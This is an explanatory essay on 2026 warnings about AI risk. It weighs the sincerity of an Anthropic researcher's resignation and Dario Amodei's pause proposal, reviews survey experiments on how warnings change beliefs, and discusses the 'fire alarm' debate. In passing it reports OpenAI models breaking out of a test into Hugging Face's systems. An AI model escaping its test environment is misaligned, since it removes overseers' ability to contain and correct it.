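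A company can appear to make a large sacrifice for safety while giving up little. On the day Amodei's essay came out, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because, with everything happening in safety, it would be "ill-advised". This sounds like a sacrifice worth billions, but Hindustan Times notes that OpenAI had already indicated it was unlikely to be ready before 2027. The newspaper calls the remark a "cheeky dig" at Anthropic, which was about to sell its own shares.

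What people gain or lose by warning about AI can help show whether they are sincere, but not whether they are right. Suppose that 30% of researchers would come to fear a catastrophe if the danger were real, and 20% would if it weren't, because the arguments are persuasive either way. Learning for certain that one researcher's warning is sincere would then multiply the odds of real danger by only 1.5, which would raise a 10% estimate to about 14%. Even that increase is too large if thousands of researchers work in the field and we hear mainly from the most frightened.

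A bad motive doesn't make a warning false. A locksmith who says your back door is easy to force may be right, even though he wants to sell you a lock. Ng lists incentives for warning about AI, but he thinks any particular person's motives are hard to guess and prefers to argue about what a policy would do.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic set off the alarm of September 2026, wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". The next day, he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation because he had left before any of his shares there vested. Employees had to stay six months before their shares became theirs to keep, and he had worked there for four.

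The conservative site Townhall (2026) collected the case against Coxon. It reports that he had worked at Anthropic for less than two months, that he had arranged an exclusive feature in *The Wall Street Journal*, and that three well-known advocates for AI regulation shared his post within 15 minutes. It also reports that in 2022 he received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who pays for much of the work on AI safety and has invested in Anthropic. Coxon said "Not at all" when asked on television whether he had worked with any third parties.

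How long Coxon worked at Anthropic remains in dispute. He says four months, while the claim of under two months relies on a commentator's reading of a conference photograph from 8 July. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, says that he spent three years at OpenAI and then "a few months" at Anthropic. A short stay limits what he could know about Anthropic but has little bearing on whether he meant what he said, though it would matter more if he had given a false figure.

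The $20,000 scholarship is too small to be much of a financial motive. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and at that salary $20,000 is less than three weeks' pay. The scholarship is better evidence of Coxon's earlier opinions, because someone who took money from a programme concerned with the long-term future in 2022 was probably thinking about AI risk before joining OpenAI. That fits sincere belief, but it makes him a less striking witness, because he may not be a neutral engineer who became alarmed by seeing the latest models.

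The quick shares could reflect a coordinated campaign or a small community whose members follow one another closely. Coordination would make Coxon's denial untrue, but it wouldn't show that his warning was insincere, since people who believe in a cause often plan their publicity. Townhall repeats the suggestion that the resignation was part of an operation to regulate AI "into oblivion", and also calls such fear "a genius marketing tactic" for AI companies. It is hard to see how one post could be designed both to bring about that regulation and to promote those companies.

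By leaving Anthropic, Coxon gave up his first shares, which by his own account would have vested in early November, less than two weeks before the company went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. He also lost his salary and perhaps the goodwill of future employers. Few insincere people would give up that much for attention, so his warning is closer to one that requires a large sacrifice than to one that requires little. But the loss may not be permanent. According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, Coxon told an audience at Stanford in November that he wasn't sure leaving had been the right decision, and added, "Maybe I'll go back."

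At the same event, the political scientist Robert Reich asked Coxon why he had kept his shares in OpenAI if the technology might kill everyone. Coxon agreed that it was "blood money" and said, "I like money, bro." People ridiculed him online, and within days he promised to donate the full value of the shares to AI safety organizations, without saying which ones. The promise would cost him a great deal if he keeps it, but he made it after the ridicule, so a wish to repair his reputation could also explain it.

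Coxon called for political action to slow down a company in which he held shares. The shares damaged his moral standing more than his credibility, because they would probably lose value if he succeeded, so keeping them gave him a reason to stay quiet.

He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared the pressure to race would force it to cut corners. His accusation that the company is gambling with people's lives is therefore mainly a forecast, and his resignation is not evidence that the forecast is right.

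### Dario Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei published his essay of 12 September while Anthropic was preparing what would become the largest share offering in history. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in June, too, the company said it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause, just after raising $65 billion and filing confidentially to go public. But Anthropic raises money so often that almost any statement it makes will fall close to a fundraising round, so the timing is weak evidence that its warnings are promotion.

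Companies also rarely warn that their product might be catastrophic just before asking people to invest in it. According to Hindustan Times, this could have led the banks handling the sale to lower the price or postpone it, and David Sacks predicted the "mother of all product-liability lawsuits" if the warnings came true. But John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia, explains that a company that has properly disclosed its risks is less exposed to claims of securities fraud if disaster strikes.

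On Monday 14 September, AI shares fell around the world. Nvidia lost 3%, AMD 4% and Intel 6%, according to the Los Angeles Times, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost 11%. If warnings about AI made the whole industry look more valuable, these prices should have risen. But the fall is weak evidence about Amodei's motives, because Anthropic had no public share price yet and bad news for chip sellers may not hurt a company that buys chips. Altman had also just ruled out a share sale in 2026, and The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm* (2026) notes that investors were already nervous about debt and high borrowing costs.

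The eventual sale does not settle whether warnings scare investors or attract them, either. Anthropic had reportedly hoped for a valuation of about $2 trillion but got $1.5 trillion, which fell to $1.3 trillion by the end of the first day's trading. The $500 billion shortfall could be taken as evidence that warnings scare investors, and the increase from $965 billion in June as evidence that they attract them, but too much else happened in between for either to be convincing.

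Amodei says that his proposal for coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In other words, he designed it to cost Anthropic as little as possible. That may be good policy, because companies are more likely to accept a plan that doesn't badly hurt their business. But it also means the proposal is little evidence that he is sincere, since an insincere chief executive could have made it with little to lose.

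Sacks had told worried companies to slow down on their own, and Karpf makes a similar point about the share sale, saying that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Amodei answers that if careful companies stop alone, careless companies or authoritarian states will build the technology first. The argument is coherent, and many people concerned about AI accept it. But someone who simply didn't want to stop would say the same thing, so readers can't tell from the argument alone whether that is his reason for continuing.

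One step Anthropic has taken alone is to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Critics doubt that this matters much. Karpf asks who will pay the evaluators, and expects that those working beside far better-paid Anthropic staff will end up applying for jobs there. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects to personal ties. It says that METR, the evaluator Amodei names in his essay, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. The article acknowledges that METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Such ties are a reason for the government to appoint and pay evaluators, but they don't show that METR has been lenient with anyone.

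In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In a close race, this is probably the biggest sacrifice he has cited. It would be a stronger signal if outsiders could check when training would otherwise have begun and whether the company was short of chips at the time. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but readers mostly have to take this claim on trust.

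Karpf, one of Amodei's sharper critics, concludes that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says, but that his worry "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". This reading seems the most plausible because it explains his early interest in safety, his real but bearable sacrifices, and his proposals that happen to suit Anthropic. It also means someone can fully trust Amodei's sincerity and still not want him to write the rules.

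Amodei's main argument doesn't depend on his character. Hugging Face itself detected the attack by OpenAI's agents, so nobody has to take his word that it happened. Whatever he stood to gain by saying that a more capable swarm could take over the internet, it should be much clearer by September 2027 whether he was right.

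## Experiments on what warnings do to beliefs

Polls taken after the warnings of September 2026 can't isolate the effect of the warnings, because too much else was in the news at the same time. A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly dividing people into groups, showing each group a different message or no message, and then asking everyone the same questions. Random division makes the groups roughly alike in age, politics and earlier worries, so if a group that saw a message ends up more alarmed than the control group that saw none, the message is probably the reason.

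### Do extinction stories distract people from present harms?

Critics of the 2023 open letters feared that talk of extinction would distract people from biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable results. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money.

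One group saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. A second group saw headlines about present harms, a third saw headlines about benefits, and the control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the tone the same across topics.

The extinction headlines made people take existential risks more seriously. On a five-point scale of how likely AI is to cause such harms or be capable of causing them, ratings were 0.28 points higher than in the control group in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third, as if about one reader in four had moved up one point. Concern about present harms, measured on the same scale, rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller, less certain amount in the third.

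The second experiment produced one hint of distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the significance of present harms' impact 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests a few will look like real effects by chance. After a correction for this, the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the third experiment, the ratings were 0.11 points higher among people who had read about extinction. Allowing for chance, that result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely.

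In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, but rated the impact of both about the same. Those impact ratings are hard to take literally if existential harms could end humanity. As with the German ratings of humanity's destruction, people may not use such scales to express how many would suffer.

A rating scale also lets people express concern about every harm at once, whereas a parliament with time for only one AI bill has to choose. The experiments therefore don't test whether warnings about extinction draw laws or money away from present harms. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that long-term discussion "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems", a claim that seems to match the strength of the evidence. Asking participants to divide a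 fixed budget between the two kinds of harm would come closer to the choice governments face.

### Beliefs move more than policy views

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans short texts about AI and the environment, or no text. The positive text described AI saving energy in buildings, and the negative one compared AI's energy use with that of whole countries. They report large shifts in beliefs and mostly smaller shifts in what people wanted done.

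| Difference from the control group, in points | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI will be good for humanity | No clear change | −10.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | No clear change | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Preference for an AI thermostat over an ordinary one | +11.2 | No clear change |
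| Intention to use AI in future | No clear change | −9.3 |

The questions on the environment and on regulation both used scales from −100 to 100. The negative text moved views of AI's environmental effect more than five times as far as it moved support for regulation, perhaps partly because people already wanted regulation. The control group's average support for regulation was 42, while its average view of AI's environmental effect was 9, close to neutral.

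The negative text was only about energy and emissions, but it also made people more pessimistic about how AI will affect humanity in general. A warning about one harm seems to lower people's opinion of AI as a whole rather than distract them from other harms. This also fits the small rise in concern about present harms in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment.

A forecast of danger may not change people's policy views. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned some of 2,440 US adults to read that AI able to replace workers on a large scale would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), which gives the abstract of their *Journal of Politics* article, the three forecasts taken together raised concern about unemployment but had no effect on support for a universal basic income, limits on automation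 or money for retraining. People who read that the job losses would begin in 2026 were generally no more worried than those who read 2060.

The experiment found that bringing the date closer doesn't add much worry. Some participants may not have believed a forecast of mass job losses within two years, in which case the message failed before it could affect their views on policy. The headline of the university's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, goes well beyond this result. In Pew's survey later that year, more than half of Americans were highly concerned about AI and jobs.

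Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, found a clearer effect on views about policy. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and had some of them read an invented politician's statement about automation and AI. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. A balanced version combined the two.

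In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement had a larger effect on people's reasons, raising the share who mentioned job losses by 12.1 points.

This is compatible with Menon and Zhang's result, because the politicians in Battiston and colleagues' study proposed a remedy along with their warning, while Menon and Zhang's participants only received a forecast. The questions also differed. Menon and Zhang asked about particular policies, and when Battiston and colleagues did so, the pattern was much less clear. Support for redistribution rose slightly after any of the statements, even the optimistic one. It seems easier to persuade people that action is needed than to persuade them to support a particular policy.

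Optimists changed their opinions more after reading the pessimistic statement, and pessimists after reading the optimistic one, so the statements brought opinions closer together. The same warning should therefore have a smaller effect in a study where most participants are already worried than in a study of hopeful people.

### Saying and doing

Battiston and colleagues also offered their participants a choice of three petitions on Change.org. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% did.

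Only about one in 14 of those who said they would sign a petition did so, even though the survey gave them a link. The optimistic and balanced statements made people about 3 points less willing to sign any petition. A warning's effect on actual signing is harder to measure because so few people signed. With roughly 2,700 people reading each statement, about 80 in each group would have signed, and a warning would have had to produce about 25 more signatures to be distinguishable from chance. Of those who did sign, 52% chose the balanced petition and 36% the pessimistic one, so the signers weren't mainly the most alarmed people.

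The gap between what people say and what they do matters for the best-known evidence that extinction is a poor campaign message. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Jobs was the strongest theme, followed by children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups.

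The study had no control group and did not measure changes in belief. It shows only which messages people preferred, so even the lowest-ranked message could still work. It also relies on people's judgement of what would make them act, which the petition results suggest is a poor guide. In the team's focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain, so even the strongest theme may not produce much action.

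Three messages is also a small sample for a theme. One line about an AI therapist lowered the score of the mental health category, which would otherwise have been about average. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, although such weapons are one way AI might cause a catastrophe. Perhaps people were rejecting an abstract description of the danger more than the danger itself.

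Two of the four researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI risk. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so they have no obvious interest in finding that warnings about it fail. The researchers suggest that these warnings fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to something nobody has experienced. These explanations are plausible, but the message test can't distinguish between them.

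*extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the prospect of total extinction makes people feel powerless because there would be nobody to rescue. It cites a Seismic survey in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, despite more warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of them from the Seismic foundation, describe that concern as steady at around 60%. Even if concern did fall, that wouldn't show that warnings backfired, because many other things happened in those two years.

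The post also gives an example of the extinction message working. Three people at the campaign group ControlAI used it to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to publicly back AI safety measures. Legislators can ask questions and have the power to act on the answers, so a message that ranks last with the general public might still be the right one for them.

### Studies without a control group

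The largest reported effects come from studies that question the same people before and after a warning, without a control group. Some of the change may come from being asked twice. Participants who estimate the probability of extinction, watch a film about AI and extinction, and then answer the same question again can also guess what answer the researchers hope for.

Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of existential risks, ran ten surveys of this kind, each showing one news article or video to 50 American or Dutch participants. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it more than articles did.

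Georgiadis also reports that on average 40% of participants became more aware of the danger, meaning that they moved AI up their list of possible causes of extinction or added it. This measure counts only rises. If people's answers vary a little each time, many will rise and about as many will fall, so counting only the rises would suggest an effect even if there were none. The average avoids this problem because it includes the falls, and it still rose by 6.8 points. The articles and videos therefore probably had some effect, but without a comparison group that watched an unrelated film, we can't tell how much of the rise they caused.

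Asking people to report their own change of mind produces even higher figures. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79% said afterwards that they were more concerned. But it is easy to tick "more concerned" after reading something alarming, and some people may do so out of politeness when their views haven't changed.

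In a more careful study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as by writing that it "thinks", changes readers' opinions. Among 718 Americans, it made hardly any difference. The study also included a small before-and-after test, in which another 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms. They became less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe.

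Hou and colleagues express the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which work like the likelihood ratios used earlier for warnings. The data on society were about 147,000 times as probable if opinions had changed as if they hadn't. The figure for safety testing was 37. But the questions about testing were different before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order, so the lower answers afterward may be due to the questions rather than the reading. The question about society was the same both times, which makes that result more secure. Comparing the 97 with the other 718 people, who answered the same surveys, would be a better test of both results.

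The study was inconclusive on whether reading three articles about catastrophic danger changed people's beliefs about losing control of AI. This is surprising, but with only 97 readers and different questions each time, the study could easily have missed a moderate change.

The study of a March 2026 event at Harvard is the most striking of these studies and also the hardest to generalize from. Nate Soares gave a short talk based on a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed surveys before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

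The median makes the change look larger than it was. Participants picked from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move in jumps. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of participants chose the same range both times.

| How much people had heard about the topic before | Number | Estimate went up | Estimate went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
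| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved the most, probably because they were hearing arguments that the others had already taken into account. They hadn't started from lower estimates, so the difference wasn't due to having more room to rise. Prior familiarity could also explain why Field's specialists barely changed their opinions after reading the case for worrying about alignment. Among the ten Harvard experts, 20% is two people, and if each was equally likely to go up or down, both would go down one time in four.

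Newcomers' confidence in their own estimates also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. An hour with a persuasive speaker is little basis for greater confidence on a question that specialists have disagreed about for years.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Before Soares spoke, its median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. Kestin and Soares had asked people to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference, though, which probably raised their answers. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so that share could rise by at most 7 points, and it rose to 96%. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems, including the pressure people may have felt to agree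 with the talk. Their results are reasonable evidence that a live argument can change the views of interested newcomers, but they provide little evidence about people who would never have come.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Brodeur and colleagues randomly varied both the message and whether it came from a scientist or a journalist. The negative text lowered people's view of AI's effect on the environment by 28 points when it came from the scientist and by 30 when it came from the journalist. The positive text raised it by between 20 and 21 points with either messenger. Of all the outcomes the team measured, the messenger clearly affected only how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge, and with so many outcomes, that one difference could easily be due to chance.

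But the journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so in effect both groups were hearing from scientists. Neither messenger stood to gain from the message. The experiment is good evidence that a newspaper can pass on a finding without weakening it, but it does little to show that a warning from Sam Altman would work as well as one from Geoffrey Hinton.

Experiments on other subjects also find that an argument's stated source can matter less than expected. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested policy messages on 1,601 Americans and found that telling readers AI had written a message didn't make it less persuasive.

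Focus groups run by the research firm Engagious seem to show the opposite. In July 2026 the firm played messages about AI risk to separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who recorded their reactions as they listened. One message argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei do. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the August groups, the firm replaced the appeal to the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

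Focus groups are small, and Engagious had no control group. It also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, for example by admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the improvement may not all be due to Hugging Face. Even so, the results needn't conflict with Brodeur's. Readers can judge an explanation of how much electricity AI uses for themselves, whoever wrote it. If they are told only that "Amodei is worried", their response depends on whether they trust him, and three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

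Participants in the July groups also supported all six safety measures that Engagious described, including incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign for such rules may therefore not need to convince anyone that AI could end humanity. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general.

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) reports that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they think AI research is having unintended consequences. People's politics predicted these views much less well than their views of climate science. A warning from an AI scientist might therefore divide the parties less than a warning about the climate. People who already think the field is careless may also readily believe a scientist who says so.

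Without an experiment, the effect of a speaker is hard to separate from the effect of what they say. One of the more effective items in Georgiadis's surveys was a CNN clip featuring Stephen Hawking. One reader of the results credited Hawking's reputation. Another pointed out that the writer James Barrat, who also appears in the clip, is a very good speaker. Either explanation could be right, because everyone who watched the clip saw both men.

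Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an experiment much better suited to the question. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each spent 40 seconds viewing a mock post on the social network Weibo that warned of a risk from AI. The post's stated source was a scientist, a government, an AI company, a traditional news outlet, a popular science influencer or an AI system. Participants rated how credible the post was and how much they feared AI, trusted AI and trusted science. The data are public, but the description published with them gives no results. About 106 people saw the post from each source, enough to detect a large difference between responses to an AI company and a scientist but probably not a small one.

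Zhang's list does not include former employees such as Jacob Coxon. Researchers could attribute the same text to a serving executive, a politician and someone who has resigned, and test whether audiences find it more credible coming from the person who resigned.

### Attention and time

People in experiments have to pay attention. Zhang's participants couldn't skip the post, Brodeur and colleagues dropped inattentive people, and Hou and colleagues discarded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong. Experiments therefore estimate a warning's effect on someone who reads it, which is larger than its effect on the average person who scrolls past it.

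Repetition might work in the other direction. Hou and colleagues suggest that even effects too small for them to detect could add up over months, or matter because so many people see the same coverage, but a single-session experiment can't show this.

A single session also can't show how long an effect lasts. Georgiadis didn't measure this, but cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If that holds for AI, the average rise of 6.8 points in people's extinction estimates would shrink to about 3.4.

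King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers to either a human manager or an algorithm that gave them tasks. Weeks later, the researchers asked the workers about the use of AI in public policy. Working for an algorithm had made little difference to their views, while factual information about the technology shifted opinion significantly. This suggests that information can sometimes change opinions more than experience does, but it is only indirect evidence about warnings because the study asked about government decisions, not catastrophe.

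Just one more questionnaire, a month later, would show whether the extra concern about extinction in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment lasts. By then, many participants would also have heard someone dismiss the risk as nonsense.

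## When experts and other voices disagree

Someone may read a frightening article about AI by one eminent scientist, hear another dismiss it, and then hear the opinions of a podcast host, a senator and a relative. How much they should learn from these people depends on how well each one can tell a dangerous technology from a safe one, and on whether they formed their views independently.

### How much a crowd of voices is worth

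Suppose that informed people warn about AI 70% of the time if the danger is real and 30% of the time if it isn't, while uninformed people warn 50% of the time either way. (These figures are invented.) A warning from someone the listener knows is informed is then about 2.33 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't (70 ÷ 30, the likelihood ratio). A warning from someone the listener knows is uninformed has a ratio of 1, so it shouldn't change how likely the listener thinks the danger is.

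Often the listener can't tell who is informed. If one voice in five is, the chance that any given voice warns is:

- 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.54 if the danger is real
- 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.46 if it isn't

An anonymous warning therefore has a ratio of 0.54 ÷ 0.46, or about 1.17. If the speakers judge independently, their ratios multiply, so five anonymous warnings have a combined ratio of 2.23. It takes more than five to match one warning from a speaker the listener knows is informed.

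Reassurance from an informed speaker has a ratio of 30 ÷ 70, or 0.43, which exactly cancels an informed warning. A listener who hears one of each should keep their original opinion. Someone who started at 10% should stay there rather than move to 50% or zero.

| What the listener hears | Likelihood ratio | A 10% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| One informed warning | 2.33 | 21% |
| One anonymous warning | 1.17 | 12% |
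| Six anonymous warnings | 2.62 | 23% |
| One informed warning and one informed reassurance | 1 | 10% |
| Five independent informed warnings | 69 | 88% |
| One informed warning that four other people repeat | 2.33 | 21% |

The same split of opinion can justify very different estimates, depending on who is speaking. If six of ten informed people warn and four reassure, a 10% estimate should rise to 38%, but if the ten are anonymous, it should rise only to 13%.

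The last two rows of the table differ because of copying. Four people who would repeat an expert's warning whether or not it was true add no evidence, so a listener who counts five separate warnings estimates 88% when the answer should be 21%. Real followers usually do some thinking of their own. If each of the four has a 50% chance of copying and otherwise makes an independent, informed judgement, the five warnings together have a ratio of 6.8 and should raise the estimate to 43%, a little more than two independent warnings would.

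People on both sides of the AI debate often repeat views they got from others. Experts read the same books, and Field found that their views fall into two clusters, each with its own assumptions about what AI is. When Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed Dario Amodei's warning in September 2026, they probably did not add two independent warnings to his. Commentators who repeat Yann LeCun's reasons for calm probably do not add independent opinions either.

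The exact numbers won't help a voter, but the example suggests that finding out who is informed, and who reached their view independently, is more useful than hearing ten more opinions.

### The smoke-filled room

People can also give reassurance too much weight. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. When all three people were real participants, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

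If each of three people had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke regardless of the others, someone would report it in 98% of groups. In the experiment, someone reported it in 38% of groups. A common explanation is that each student took the other two's calm faces as separate judgements that all was well, when the others were only trying to look calm while they waited for someone to react.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, thinks people behave much the same way about AI. They feel uneasy, see that respectable colleagues seem relaxed, and mistake their fear of looking foolish for doubt about the danger.

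He argues that a fire alarm solves this problem in a building, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, which makes it socially safe to leave. But he argues that AI will never have such an alarm, because people will be able to dispute every sign that comes before AGI itself.

Yudkowsky argues partly from history. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and ran one three years later. When people don't yet know how to do something, it feels equally remote whether it is two years away or fifty. Researchers also judge how far off an advance is by how hard their own work is, and their work will always be hard because experts are paid to work on difficult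 problems.

Milestones don't settle disagreements about AI progress, since people can decide afterwards that the task was easier than it looked, as many did when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Some forecasters may get the timing right, but other people can't tell which ones.

At one conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He concluded that confident talk about the distant future came from a sense of what was respectable to say, not from a worked-out model of progress. This is only one anecdote, but the question is worth asking any confident forecaster, including one who expects disaster.

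He also suggests a test for people who say they are too uncertain to act. They should imagine that everyone else shares their estimate of when AGI will arrive and thinks it right to act on it. If they would then act without hesitation, other people's opinions were holding them back, not uncertainty about AI.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), who leads the AI Impacts surveys, doubts that even real fire alarms work this way. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with unconcerned actors stayed where they were even though a fire alarm was also ringing. She suspects that when alarms do empty a building, it is often because they wake people up, someone in authority insists, or the noise is unbearable.

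In her view, groups usually become alarmed gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another goes to look, and each person who speaks up makes it less embarrassing for the next. People acted on the ozone hole without any single moment that convinced everybody. Small groups of scientists worried first, and a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences helped bring about national bans on the chemicals responsible.

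Grace accepts that shame about looking frightened probably makes people less cautious, but she isn't sure the smoke experiment shows it. Students who stayed in the room said afterwards that they hadn't thought there was a fire. They had attributed the smoke to steam, air conditioning or smog, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Three people also have more information than one, so the calm groups may sometimes be right and the nervous individuals wrong.

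Bystanders often act in real emergencies. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video footage from three places, in which at least one bystander intervened in about 90% of public conflicts, most often when many people were around. This needn't contradict Latané and Darley, because it is much easier to recognize a fight than to know what white vapour means. It seems similarly hard to tell whether AI is an emergency.

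Yudkowsky tells people to act now, because they will feel just as uncertain until it is too late. Grace tells them to keep weighing the evidence while correcting for a bias towards calm. She also points out that people build fire alarms and agree how to respond before there is a fire, when planning for one doesn't make anyone look scared. The AI company staff who asked in July 2026 for a way to slow development down, in case it became necessary, were in effect asking governments to make this kind of preparation.

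### Was 2026 a fire alarm?

The explainer *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes an alarm from a "warning shot". It gives an AI trying to break out of a laboratory as an example of a warning shot, and an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of a fire alarm, provided people had widely agreed that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. An AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, and two OpenAI models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, but neither event brought agreement. In November 2026, after AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a physicist still wrote that there was no risk of superintelligence coming.

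So far this is what Yudkowsky predicted. He also expected any general panic to have a silly cause, such as a Hollywood film, and to be about fairly trivial dangers. That guess has done badly, since insiders set off the alarm of September 2026 and they were talking about extinction.

The order of events that autumn fits Grace's account better. Jacob Coxon spoke first, then Evan Hubinger, then Amodei and rival chief executives, and in November Meta's AI chief. Each later speaker probably found it easier to speak because others already had. The later warnings are therefore weaker evidence than the first, even though they came from more famous people.

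Grace also expected a later stage in which the people who have left the building and those still inside begin to resent each other. By then, people voice a fear to fit in with their own side. YouGov found concern about extinction rising among liberals but not among conservatives, which looks like the start of this. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that competing interpretations of AI can create political coalitions and collective action, and so change the course of the technology. He supports this with historical comparisons, such as bank runs that start because people expect them, rather than experiments.

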